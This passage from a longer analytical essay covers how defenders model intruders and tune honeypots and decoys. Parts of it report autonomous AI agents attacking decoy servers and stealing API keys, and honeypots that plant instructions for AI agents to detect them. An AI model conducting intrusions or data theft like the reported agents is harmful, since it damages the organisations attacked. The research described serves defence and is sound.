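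None of this requires a latent type. A chain that also recorded whether the intruder opened a document last time would predict the same 70% from counts alone. But tracking the full history over ten listings would mean keeping counts for 1,024 possible histories, while the latent-type model still needs only three numbers (the share of people and the two rates). That is compression in Dennett's sense, so the type describes a real pattern, though not necessarily a mental one.

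### Goal, habit or tool

Whoever set up the example chose the labels "script" and "person". A fitting procedure would return only two numbered types, with rates of 0.05 and 0.8, and an analyst would have to name them. The 0.8 type could be any of at least three things.

An attacker type in a fitted model could represent a goal. An intruder who wants salary data opens documents that might hold it, and should stop after finding it. The type could also represent a habit of opening whatever turns up, which would continue after the salary data was found. Or it could be a label for a tool, a program with a line of code that opens documents after every listing. In that case, the rate at which documents are opened after a listing might change overnight when somebody releases a new version.

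The log in the example fits all three, because it records only whether the intruder opened a document. The model doesn't distinguish them either. It predicts a 0.8 probability that the intruder will open an empty file, and the same probability for a second copy of something the intruder already has. Those predictions are wrong if the intruder has a goal, so the type functions most like a habit.

The model also does poorly on the criteria for a model of a mind. It links one cue to one response and does not represent what the intruder believes a file is. The 87% is a degree of confidence about the intruder, which is easy to confuse with a belief the intruder holds. The model does not include the intruder's own confidence that "payroll-backup" is real, called $p$ earlier.

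Fitting the model to a more detailed log could make the type more like a mental state. If the type also predicted that an intruder would check dates, look for a file that somebody had moved and try another route when the first failed, "wants the payroll" would be a reasonable name for it. Models with an explicit goal include such a variable from the start, whereas a model with numbered types would have one only if fitting it to the data happened to produce one.

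The types that analysts recover from commands in published work are often tools. *Identifying botnet IP address clusters using natural language processing techniques* (2021) describes a model of which terms occur in honeypot sessions, grouped by IP address. Addresses with similar statistics belonged to the same botnet, a network of hijacked machines that run the same software.

The same goes for AI attackers. Here the latent type is the language model behind the agent, which is close to a brand name. Pasquini and colleagues cite a system called Trace that identified the model's family in 98% of sessions from the agent's shell commands alone, though the test covered only seven models, one per family, in a single practice scenario. Their own traps are fake services that require a written explanation before handing over credentials. The traps told 15 models apart with about 90% accuracy, using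 both the agent's answer when asked to name its model and its writing style. When the researchers instructed agents to give a false name, the style still gave useful evidence.

Some labels sound like goals. SoK describes language models that read attackers' commands and assign tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog whose entries include gaining persistence and stealing data. The survey's leading example is *LogPrécis* (2023), which it calls a proof of concept limited by the lack of large, well-labeled datasets. A model trained on such labels learns how analysts interpret commands, so it may model the analysts' judgments reasonably well.

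### Who is in the logs

The example's 30% share of people is far too high for servers open to the whole internet. *Ghost Without Shell* (Valeros, Sladić and Garcia, 2026) reports 177,622 sessions in which a visitor logged in to one of eleven honeypots over fifteen days. In 99.23% of them, the visitor never opened an interactive shell, where someone types commands and reads the replies. Interactive sessions made up 0.10%.

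The typical visit is very short. According to Help Net Security's *Non-interactive SSH attacks dominate after login* (2026), non-interactive visitors log in, run one command and leave in under a second. The most common commands identify the machine's operating system or processor. In a separate dataset from the Czech operator CZ.NIC, 92.67% of sessions that included any commands had exactly one.

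These figures count kinds of session, so they give only a rough idea of how many intruders are people, because a script can open a shell and a person can send a single command. Speed helps to tell them apart in individual cases. *22 Seconds to Compromise* (Jiminez, 2026) describes an intruder who logged in, planted a backdoor key, changed the administrator's password and surveyed the system within 22 seconds, which Jiminez takes to rule out a human.

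The same evidence should give a lower probability of "person" when people make up a smaller share of intruders. If that share were 0.1% and everything else in the example stayed the same, one opened document would raise the probability to only 1.6%, and passing 50% would take three in a row.

Short sessions cause a worse problem, because they may make the types impossible to learn. If every intruder lists files only once, the log yields a single rate, 27.5%, which fits a mixture of scripts and people and a population of identical intruders equally well. To recover two types and their shares from the log alone, an analyst needs at least three listings from the same intruder. Grouping sessions by address, as the botnet study did, can supply them, but it may merge different intruders who share a machine.

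There is even less data on AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) hid instructions for language models in the text that their honeypot displayed. One asked for a made-up command to be run, which an ordinary script would ignore but an agent might do. Because a person might do it too, they also measured response times. Their test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than people can read and type. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 interactions and found 8 possible agents. At least one of the 8 was probably a person, because the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds.

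That rate is probably too low for 2026. It comes from an early trial on one kind of public server, and it excludes agents that ignore planted instructions, as developers increasingly train models to do. A later vendor blog post, Dropzone AI's *AI Hackers in the Wild*, also reports a tiny share, with 2 confirmed cases in 12.4 million honeypot interactions. Valeros and colleagues found no mention of AI models in their sessions, but this doesn't rule out agents, since an agent has no need to mention a model.

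By late 2026 there was clear evidence of individual agents. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes one that attacked an Amazon Web Services (AWS) decoy. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error and tried five ways to extract data. About a quarter of its actions came within half a second of the previous one, but it paused for 30 to 68 seconds when it changed strategy. AWS judged with moderate confidence that it was an autonomous agent, because a person would have needed hours to understand the decoy's unfamiliar tools and a fixed script could not have used them. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) adds that those tools had no public documentation.

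This log is better evidence of a goal than a series of opened documents, because trying to move the same data by five different routes makes sense if the agent wanted the data moved. A Markov chain would treat the attempts as a sequence of unrelated commands.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure, however, for how much of today's intrusion traffic comes from AI agents. One agent isn't enough to estimate the share, and the attackers' own labels don't help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that ordinary bots now claim to be well-known AI agents. The security company Sophos says in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that proving the use of AI in an attack remains difficult.

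### Agents that learned from human text

A defender could fit a model only to sessions by AI agents. No human typed the commands in those sessions, but the language models behind the agents were trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so an agent may well open "payroll-backup" for the same reason a person would.

Information theory puts a limit on how much about people can reach the defender's model by this route. Let $H$ be some fact about people, $A$ the agents' logged actions and $M$ the fitted model. If $M$ depends on $H$ only through the log, then

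$$I(H;M) \le I(H;A),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information that Kumar and Garrabrant discuss. The model can't contain more information about people than the agents' actions give away. That may still be a good deal, since a log of which names attract agents is partly a log of human naming conventions.

If indirect human influence is enough to make a model a human model, almost every model is one. People wrote the scripts that botnets run, and a script that searches for files called "passwords" reflects where people keep passwords. A design without human models would then have to forbid models of ordinary malware as well.

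It seems more useful to ask whether the model would also predict people. A defender could fit it to AI agents' sessions and test it on sessions by human intruders. If it predicted them much better than chance, it would have captured some human behavior, whatever its training data. One interview gives some reason to expect poor results. In Kantrowitz's *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, the head of the security company Horizon3 says that expert humans click on decoys 37% of the time and AI attackers 92%. His company sponsored the interview and has an interest in the subject, so the exact figures deserve caution, but if the gap is anywhere near that size, a model of agents would predict people poorly.

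The result could also differ between parts of the model. What it had learned about the appeal of the name "payroll" might carry over to humans, but the half-second gaps between commands would not.

Captured instructions are much more direct evidence of what attackers want. Amazon's decoys collected the working memory of agents in one campaign, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The operators had told their agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries, to prefer companies' live sites over personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by what it gave access to. A sequence model fitted to those records would learn from a written statement of what some people wanted, even though a machine took every action in the log.

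## Models with explicit goals and beliefs, and what logs cannot settle

Defenders rarely capture an attacker's written instructions, so some designers include a goal or belief as a variable in the attacker model and estimate its value from logs. These models make it easier to see what a behavioral model leaves out, but the fitted value of a variable labeled "goal" isn't necessarily a goal.

### A score for every server

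Security games are mathematical models in which a defender protects several targets and an attacker picks one. Many of them assume "quantal response", which means that the attacker usually picks the best target but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If $U_i$ is the value that the attacker expects from target $i$, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}.$$

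The number $\lambda$ measures how consistent the attacker is. At zero, the attacker picks at random, and at very high values the attacker always takes the best target.

Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*, use a rule of this kind in which the value depends on what a server looks like. Every server has features, such as its operating system and its open ports. The defender can fake what the server displays, at a cost, but the real features stay the same. If $x_{ik}$ is the displayed value of feature $k$ on server $i$, then

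$$P(i) = \frac{f(x_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j)}, \qquad f(x_i) = \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k x_{ik}\Big).$$

The defender estimates the weights $w_k$ from past attacks. Suppose two decoys are identical, except that one shows an odd-looking banner. If intruders choose the one without the banner 73 times out of 100, the weight on the banner is $\ln(27/73)$, or about $-1$. Shi and colleagues prove that a defender with $m$ features can learn the scores from $m$ suitably chosen arrangements of displays, and that the number of attacks needed grows only polynomially. If attackers try to mislead the defender in a small enough share of cases, the guaranteed error at most triples.

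The defender then uses the scores to decide what to fake. In a case study of a credit bureau's ten-machine network, a simulated attacker looked for Linux machines that ran both a database and a mail service. The algorithm disguised a mail server of little value as one of these and hid the mail service on the two most valuable databases. The defender's expected loss fell from 0.56 to 0.325, where 1 is the worst possible. Since the attackers in all these experiments were simulated, the results don't show how well the scores would describe real intruders.

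Shi and colleagues call the scores the attacker's preferences. The scores rank the options and sit in the formula where a utility would, but they measure how attractive a target looks to the attacker, which depends on both belief and desire. For example, the paper gives a low score to a target that an attacker avoids because it looks "too good to be true". That attacker may badly want the payroll files the target appears to hold, but doubt that they are there. The target would get the same low score for an attacker with no interest in the files.

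A model can mix goals and beliefs even when it has a variable named "belief". Turner, Guidetti and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception*, propose that an attacker engages with a target when belief $B$ exceeds scepticism $S$, with an adjustment for the attacker's experience and reconnaissance and the quality of the deception. They define $B$ as the belief that the target is valuable enough to exploit, so it is partly about value. Their formula uses only the difference $B - S$, so raising both numbers by the same amount changes no predictions, and decisions alone can't reveal either number. Turner and colleagues plan to run hacking contests with biometric measurements, which might help.

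### Rewards inferred from whole sessions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that an agent seems to pursue from its actions. The reward $R(s,a)$ says how much the agent gains from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. One common version assumes that the agent favors sessions with a high total reward. If the results of each action are predictable, the probability of a session $\tau$ is

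$$P(\tau \mid R) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(\sum_t R(s'_t,a'_t)\big)},$$

where the sum in the denominator covers every possible session. Designers fit the reward by maximum likelihood.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain that researchers often prefer inferring a reward to copying a policy because a reward is usually a shorter description of the task and carries over better to new environments. Suppose the fitted reward is 10 for copying the payroll files, minus a small amount for each command. If the defender blocks the usual route to the files, the model can compute the next-best route, whereas a table of habits has no entry for the new situation.

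But this version also assumes that the intruder knows the network, including where the files are now. It therefore fails the false-belief test even though it has an explicit goal.

Decoys make this problem worse. An intruder who copies invented records from "payroll-backup" wanted real ones and made a mistake. A model without beliefs can explain the copying only through the reward, so the fitted reward assigns value to invented records. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the reasons that people depart systematically from rational choice, and report that methods that treat errors as random noise give wrong results when mistakes are repeated. The more often a decoy fools people, the more misleading the fitted reward becomes. A designer could reward the intruder for copying anything that looks like payroll data, but that reward would again depend on appearances.

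### Planning over what the attacker believes

A better solution is to represent the attacker's belief separately. Zhu and colleagues describe hypergames, which contain both the actual game and the game as the attacker perceives it. In *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020) go further and let the defender plan around beliefs that change during the attack.

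A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see the true state of its surroundings and acts on probabilities. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about another agent's mind. Here the defender considers possible attackers $m$, each with a belief about the machine and a "frame" that includes a reward. The defender's own belief $\beta(s,m)$ gives a probability to every combination of a machine state $s$ and an attacker $m$. After the defender takes action $d$ and observes $y$, the new belief is

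$$\beta'(s',m') \propto \sum_{s,m} \beta(s,m) \sum_{a,o} P(a \mid m)\, P(s' \mid s,a,d)\, P(y \mid s',a,d)\, P(o \mid s',a,d)\, P(m' \mid m,a,o).$$

In this formula, the attacker's belief and goal determine their action $a$. This action and the defender's action together change the state of the machine. The defender then observes $y$, while the attacker observes $o$ and updates their belief. The defender chooses actions by looking ahead through many such steps.

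Shinde and colleagues applied this to a honeypot with 4,608 possible states. The honeypot held no valuable data, but the attacker didn't know that. Some attackers wanted to steal private data, some to alter data that a business depends on, and some to gain lasting control of the machine. The attackers assumed that a real machine would hold either private data or business data, but not both, so an attacker who found both began to suspect decoys.

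In 30 simulated trials, the planning defender kept attackers busy for an average of 5.90 steps, compared with 4.30 for a defender who used no decoys. Setting out every decoy at the start reduced the average to 3.26, because attackers often found data they didn't expect and left. The planning defender waited for hints about the attacker's goal before choosing the bait, and often identified the goal within six steps. In a variant where attackers initially believed there was a 10% chance of decoys, they often left quickly. Their goals were the same and only this belief had changed, so the model responds to an edited belief as a model of a mind should.

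The model's attackers clearly have beliefs and desires, but the designers supplied these instead of discovering them in the logs. They wrote down three possible goals and rules for how beliefs change, and the defender only had to work out which goal it was facing. The simulated attackers also followed policies computed from the defender's own model, so that model was exactly right about them. In a second test, on a real computer, the attacker was again a program and not a human, and the defender was slightly less certain of its goal because the logs were noisier.

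People may also update their beliefs badly. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, give the attacker a reward and a separate belief about which deception is active. A rational attacker updates this belief by Bayes' rule, but Yang and Zhu point out that an attacker with confirmation bias may keep it despite contrary evidence. This leaves more to infer from the log, because an intruder who stays on "payroll-backup" after several odd replies might want the files enough to take the risk, or might be ignoring the evidence.

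### Ten or five

Suppose that a fake server is worth nothing to intruders and that they don't mind setting off alarms. One intruder values the files on "payroll-backup" at 10 but, because of an odd banner, gives the server a 50% chance of being fake. Another values the files at 5 and has no doubts. Both expect a value of 5 from opening the server:

$$0.5 \times 10 = 1 \times 5.$$

If the alternative is a server that is certainly worth 5, quantal response predicts that each intruder will open "payroll-backup" half the time. The defender could not tell the two intruders apart even after recording a million of these choices.

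Removing the banner makes the two intruders behave differently. The first now expects 10, while the second still expects 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the first opens "payroll-backup" with probability $e^{0.2 \times 5}/(1 + e^{0.2 \times 5})$, or 73%, and the second still opens it 50% of the time.

A defender who keeps changing decoys to see what works therefore collects data that can separate an attacker's beliefs from their desires, even if the defender has no interest in either, which a honeypot that always looks the same doesn't provide. Shinde and colleagues make a similar point about goals. Searches for private files, critical files and security holes look much alike in a log, so without offering bait it is hard to tell from an attacker's first few actions what they are after.

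However, the result of removing the banner has another explanation. A third intruder might have no doubts but dislike the banner, perhaps because servers with that banner tend to be slow. If the files are worth 10 and the dislike takes off 5, this intruder behaves exactly like the one who doubts. The two differ only once the defender changes what the server seems to hold. The table shows the value each intruder expects when the files are worth 10 and when they are worth 20.

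| Intruder | Banner | No banner | Banner, files worth double | No banner, files worth double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the files at 10, doubts servers with the banner | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Values the files at 5, has no doubts | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Values the files at 10, dislikes the banner | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Doubt scales the value of the files, while dislike subtracts a fixed amount from it. If the defender offers two copies of the more valuable server, one with the banner and one without, the doubting intruder picks the copy without the banner 88% of the time, and the intruder who dislikes the banner does so 73% of the time.

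The simple score used by Shi and colleagues can only add effects, so it always represents a banner as something the attacker dislikes. They also tried scores computed by a small neural network, which can multiply effects. With enough varied data, such a network could learn to combine something like belief with something like desire, without anyone having labeled either.

### Any desire fits any behavior

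The 88% figure doesn't rule out an intruder who dislikes the banner either. Perhaps that intruder takes more care when more is at stake, so that $\lambda$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 for the more valuable files. The difference in value is 5 instead of 10, but $0.4 \times 5 = 0.2 \times 10$, so this intruder also picks the copy without the banner 88% of the time. Another experiment could test whether $\lambda$ rises, but somebody could adjust the decision rule again to fit the result.

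Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this can go on forever. They call whatever turns a reward into behavior a "planner", which includes all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If $F$ is the planner and $R$ the reward, an observer sees only the resulting policy

$$\pi = F(R).$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Without an assumption about the planner, behavior therefore can't rule out any desire.

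This is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell discussed in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning. Even when an agent plans perfectly, more than one reward can explain what it does. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, changes neither the agent's choices nor its preferences. Watching a perfect planner in enough different environments removes the more serious ambiguities, but no number of environments is enough if the planner is unknown.

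Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle what an intruder wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the planner and the reward. Suppose an intruder usually goes for payroll files but makes some typical human mistakes. The sensible explanation is that the intruder wants the files and plans imperfectly, which requires describing both a goal and a particular pattern of mistakes. The intruder might instead want nothing and just behave this way, or want only to perform exactly the actions in the log. These explanations are implausible but shorter, because they need little more than a description of the behavior. Even the explanation that the intruder hates payroll files and always does the opposite of what would be best is about as short as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

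Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't happen in reasonable languages, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

They conclude that inferring desires takes "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. People constantly make these assumptions about each other. Dennett's intentional stance includes one, because it starts by treating the agent as rational. A model that infers a believable desire from a log therefore contains an assumption that wasn't in the log, about how minds turn desires into actions. This assumption need not be specifically human. Bayes' rule and quantal response could describe a program as well as a person, but a planner with loss aversion is a theory of human psychology, whatever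 data the designer fits it to.

The ambiguity matters less to a defender than to someone building an AI system to give people what they want. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data, and analyze how this affects what the learned reward can be used for. An assistant that mistook an intruder who wants payroll files for one who hates them would do the opposite of what the intruder wants. A defender who made the same mistake would lose nothing as long as the planner was reversed too, because the model would predict the same actions. The choice between ten and five does matter to the defender, who should remove the banner in one case and offer more tempting files in the other.

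### Reading biases from commands

The GAMBiT project tried to infer mental quantities from the behavior of human hackers. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports three rounds of experiments in which 61 participants each spent two days attacking a simulated business network of 38 virtual machines. In two of the rounds, the team planted "triggers", decoys designed to provoke particular biases. One trigger was a group of accounts with names ending in "-adm" that seemed to have administrator rights but didn't. It targeted base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Another was a note containing login details, which offered a quick but risky alternative to a slower, more reliable route.

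Participants who faced triggers did not get as far into the network as the control group (p = 0.0495). In the second trigger round, they aimed 49.5% of their commands at the 13 machines on the real attack path, compared with 67.8% for the control group (p = 0.003). They also set off more alerts on one machine (p = 0.0381).

The result for depth only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and the team ran quite a few tests. The groups also took part at different times: the first trigger group from July to September 2024, the control group in November and December, and the second trigger group in February and March 2025. A steady change over time can't easily explain why the middle group got furthest, but other differences between the rounds might. The psychological explanation is also less certain than the effect. For instance, the fake administrator accounts made no detectable difference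 to how often participants used administrator accounts.

Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, avoided the problem of timing by designing two similar hacking challenges and giving each participant one with a trigger and one without. The trigger worked in only one challenge, where participants spent 30.96 seconds on pages with no security hole, compared with 9.54 seconds without the trigger (p = 0.016). In one challenge, the trigger was a log in which half the entries pointed to a useless page, while the control group had no log. Looking at a page that a log keeps mentioning is fairly sensible, so extra time there wouldn't necessarily be a sign of bias. Hitaj and colleagues caution that attack data contain no direct measure of bias.

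GAMBiT nevertheless estimates biases from such data. A language model translates security alerts into a list of attack techniques. A "Theory-of-Mind Defender Agent" then assigns a probability to each of five models of the attacker, each with a utility function for a different bias. This is about as explicit as a model of a mind can be, but its rules depend heavily on normative assumptions. The agent treats a preference for actions that are unlikely to be detected as loss aversion. The trigger with the note is based on almost the opposite assumption, that loss-averse hackers will try the risky login details immediately because the slower route feels like a loss of time. The same hurried login is therefore evidence against loss aversion under the first rule and evidence for it under the second. Each rule is reasonable, but they are based on different ideas of what the hacker is afraid of losing.

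Other rules have similar problems. The estimate of base rate neglect rises when a hacker repeats an action that just worked or abandons one that just failed, but both are often good practice. Targeting accounts with "admin" in their names counts as availability bias, a preference for whatever comes to mind easily, though Beltz and colleagues acknowledge that this can be rational.

The experiments didn't test whether the agent's estimates help a defender, because the team fixed the triggers in advance. The team plans to let an automated defender choose them in future work. The results are therefore evidence that decoys can divert people, regardless of whether the agent's estimates were accurate.

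### Whether psychology improves prediction

There is some evidence from outside security on whether named mental quantities make predictions more accurate. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review attempts to predict which of two gambles people will choose. Theories from psychology and economics put the probability of choosing a gamble in proportion to

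$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \pi(p_i)\,u(x_i)\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$, $u$ is how much the person values that outcome, and $\pi$ describes how people distort probabilities. A neural network can learn the functions $u$ and $\pi$ from data while the formula keeps them apart. An unconstrained network has no such formula and can combine the odds and payoffs in any way that fits.

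In a 2015 competition that supplied data on 90 pairs of gambles, psychological models tended to beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained network beat every existing theory. But a model that mixed the classic theories performed just as well and became accurate with far less data.

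This suggests that including explicit goals and beliefs in a model helps most when data is scarce, as it is for human intruders. It helps less with scripts, which produce plenty of data and have little psychology to model.

The evidence is indirect, because the people in these studies knew the odds and payoffs of each gamble. An intruder at "payroll-backup" has to guess the odds from a display that the defender controls. A model of the intruder has to account for both that guess and the choice that follows, and the gambling studies didn't test whether any model could do both.

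## Decoys tuned by their results, with no model of the attacker

A defender can also tune decoys without modeling the intruder's guess or the choice that follows. The defender only has to try several decoys, count how often each one works, and show the best one more often.

### One number for each file name

The simplest program of this kind is a bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to find out what each one pays while also trying to win. The program keeps one number $Q$ for each option, which is roughly its average payoff so far. After trying an option and receiving a reward $r$, it updates that option's number:

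$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q).$$

After each try, the program moves $Q$ toward the new reward by a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, of the gap between them. If $\alpha$ is $1/n$ on the $n$th try, $Q$ is exactly the average of the rewards so far. A fixed value such as 0.1 gives recent results more weight, which helps if intruders' habits change.

Suppose a defender rotates three names for one fake file and shows each name to 40 intruders. The reward is 1 if the intruder opens the file and 0 otherwise.

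| File name | Intruders who opened it | Stored number |
|---|---|---|
| notes.txt | 12 of 40 | 0.30 |
| payroll-2026.xlsx | 26 of 40 | 0.65 |
| old-invoices.zip | 9 of 40 | 0.225 |

If the next intruder who sees the payroll file opens it, the file's number rises to $0.65 + (1 - 0.65)/41$, or about 0.659. The only other thing the program keeps from the visit is a count of tries.

A program that always chose the current leader could abandon a good name after a few unlucky visits. A common remedy is to choose a name at random on some visits. If the program does this on 10% of visits, it shows the payroll file about 93% of the time and keeps testing the other two names. The continued testing matters most for these two weaker names, since the gap between 12 and 9 could easily be chance.

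With this reward, 0.65 is also an estimate of the probability that the next intruder will open the file, so the program contains a tiny attacker model. But this model meets almost none of the criteria for a model of a mind. It gives no probability for a file called "salaries.xlsx", has no variable that links several cues to several actions, and does not depend on what each intruder has seen. If an engineer changed 0.65 to 0.2, the program would just show the payroll file less often.

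### Honeypots rewarded for long sessions

A honeypot has to choose a reply to every command, and one reply can affect whether the intruder stays for the next. Reinforcement learning deals with this by storing a number for each pair of a situation $s$ (the "state") and an action $a$. One common rule is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0, this is the bandit rule applied separately in each situation.

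For example, suppose two replies to a download command each earn one point immediately. After the first reply, the intruder leaves. After the second, the honeypot's next reply is worth 20 points. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the first reply's number settles at 1 and the second's at $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$. The program learns to choose the second reply without storing anything about why intruders leave after the first.

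According to Pittman and Alaee (2023), in *To What Extent Are Honeypots and Honeynets Autonomic Computing Systems?*, honeypots described as "learning" mostly use reinforcement learning and adjust themselves to make visits last as long as possible. Some also have a second aim, as in *Asguard* (Touch and Colin, 2021), where the reward balances keeping the attacker connected against the risk that the attacker takes over the honeypot.

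An early example, Heliza (Wagener and colleagues, 2011), sent intruders provocative messages to keep them engaged, according to *Q-Cowrie* (Var Naseri, Welch and colleagues, 2026). Its designers assumed that the attackers were human. Dowling, Schukat and Barrett built a honeypot for bots instead, which they describe in *New framework for adaptive and agile honeypots* (2020). It has 75 states, which represent commands, and it can allow a command, block it or substitute something else. It therefore stores at most 225 numbers, one for each combination of state and action. The reward encourages replies that draw out more of the attack.

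Dowling and colleagues ran this honeypot on the open internet for 30 days alongside a standard one. A variant of Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices, dominated the traffic to both. Its attack consisted of 44 commands. On the standard honeypot, the attack never got past the first eight. The learning honeypot had drawn out all 44 after 19 days. The researchers attribute this partly to its getting past the malware's checks for honeypots. But the test compared only one honeypot of each kind, and the Mirai variant was unusually easy to learn from because it kept repeating the same attack.

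*Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) applies the method to a network of eleven honeypots. There is one state for each honeypot, one for the real network, and one for an attacker who has left. At each honeypot, the defender can eject the attacker, silently record them, or engage them at a low or high level. The reward is the value of the information gained minus a penalty for engagement. In the long run, the best policy kept the attacker among the honeypots 91% of the time, including 41% in the fake database that mattered most. In repeated simulations, the learned value of one choice reached the correct figure after about 400 steps on average. The percentages depend on the attacker behavior the researchers assumed, because no real intruders took part.

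Huang and Zhu point out that attackers reveal their true methods only while they don't know they are in a honeypot. Those who find out may leave or deliberately mislead the defender. The model represents discovery through how likely attackers are to leave and how long they stay before leaving. The program could therefore receive the same reward for an attacker who stayed to mislead the defender as for one who believed the honeypot was real.

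The 2026 honeypot Q-Cowrie has eight states, which represent stages of an attack. It can allow, block or delay an intruder's actions, or insult the intruder. An intruder who tries to change a file's permissions may get the reply "Changing permissions won't change your chances". When Q-Cowrie blocks a malicious download, it imitates a failed address lookup so that the intruder will blame the link or the network. These replies depend on a fair amount of psychology, which the designers supplied when they wrote them, just as the programmers supplied the intelligence in Block's conversation machine. Q-Cowrie learns only when to use each reply.

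Var Naseri and colleagues also note that a honeypot that learns only from results, with its numbers all starting at zero, has to learn by giving poor replies to real intruders, who may recognize it before it improves. They therefore used logs of about 410,000 sessions from an ordinary honeypot to model how attackers move between stages, and set Q-Cowrie's starting numbers by simulating attacks with that model. This makes Q-Cowrie partly a model fitted to logs. They report 94% "successful dynamic response generation" and an 80% improvement in adaptability and learning, but neither figure measures how many intruders took the honeypot for a real machine.

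### Asking people what they would attack

Human intruders are too rare for a honeypot to learn much from them by trial and error, and questionnaires are faster. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) showed people text that an attacker might see after breaking in, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Participants marked any line they would try to exploit and any line they would avoid because they suspected a trap, or left the text unmarked.

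The 47 participants were 35 security professionals and 12 people who play in hacking competitions. They gave 3,669 answers to 174 texts, typically in about 19 seconds each. The researchers had planted decoys in 71 of the texts and real weaknesses in 23, and the other 80 contained neither. When a text contained a decoy, participants chose to exploit it in 37% of answers and recognized it as a trap in 15%.

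File names varied widely in appeal. Participants wanted to exploit a decoy called "private-key.pem" in 66% of answers, "backup.tar.gz" in 61%, "passwords.txt" in 46% and "SPAM_list.pdf" in 17%. When the first two names appeared as real weaknesses, the figures were almost the same, at 67% and 61%. That makes sense, because participants saw only the names and couldn't check what was behind them.

Decoys also distracted people from real weaknesses. Across five kinds of decoy, participants marked the real weakness in 87 answers when there was no decoy and in 68 when there was one, a fall of 22% (p = 0.0013). Two fake lines in web servers' replies accounted for most of the effect.

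Because participants marked the names they suspected were traps, the questionnaire can distinguish suspicion from lack of interest, which a bandit's counts can't do. Participants often marked "passwords.txt" as a trap but were less suspicious of names containing "backup" or "config". The result is still a ranking, though, with no tested explanation of why one name seems more suspicious than another. Kahlhofer and colleagues suggest that decoys should be neither too obvious nor too well hidden, which is sensible advice but doesn't predict where a new name would rank.

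The exact percentages are uncertain because some names received only 30 to 40 answers and participants knew that there were traps. Participants also chose something to exploit in 44% of answers to texts with no planted decoy or weakness. Three of the file names had appeared in an earlier experiment on public file-sharing sites, where real visitors ranked them in the same order. The match is encouraging, but three names would fall in the same order by chance one time in six.

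Kahlhofer and colleagues also propose scoring decoys higher when people want to exploit them and lower when people ignore or avoid them, and suggest using these scores to train autonomous agents. A program trained this way would learn from people's stated suspicions, even if it stored only one score per decoy.

### Selection for being believed

If Zhu and colleagues are right that deception works by manipulating beliefs, a program that keeps the most successful decoys will tend to keep those that people believe, and it doesn't need to represent belief to do so. Natural selection produced harmless flies that look like wasps in much the same way. Birds avoided the more convincing flies, so those flies left more offspring, though nothing in the process modeled what birds think.

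The stored number for the payroll file shows how this works. Let $b$ be the share of intruders who take the file to be real, including those who never consider that it might be fake. Let $w$ be the share of these believers who open it, and $u$ the share of the remaining intruders who open it anyway. In the long run,

$$Q \approx bw + (1-b)u.$$

The program stores only $Q$, but choosing names with a high $Q$ favors names with a high $b$ whenever believers are more likely than doubters to open the file. If 65% of intruders open a file and doubters never do, $u$ is 0, and $b$ must be at least 0.65 because $w$ can't be more than 1. If one doubter in ten opens it, the minimum for $b$ falls to about 0.61.

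A program could therefore be under constant pressure to deceive people even if an inspector examined every variable and correctly concluded that none represents a belief. The pressure comes from the reward and from the people who respond to the decoys. Removing a variable labeled "attacker's belief" from another system would not remove this pressure if that system still kept whatever worked.

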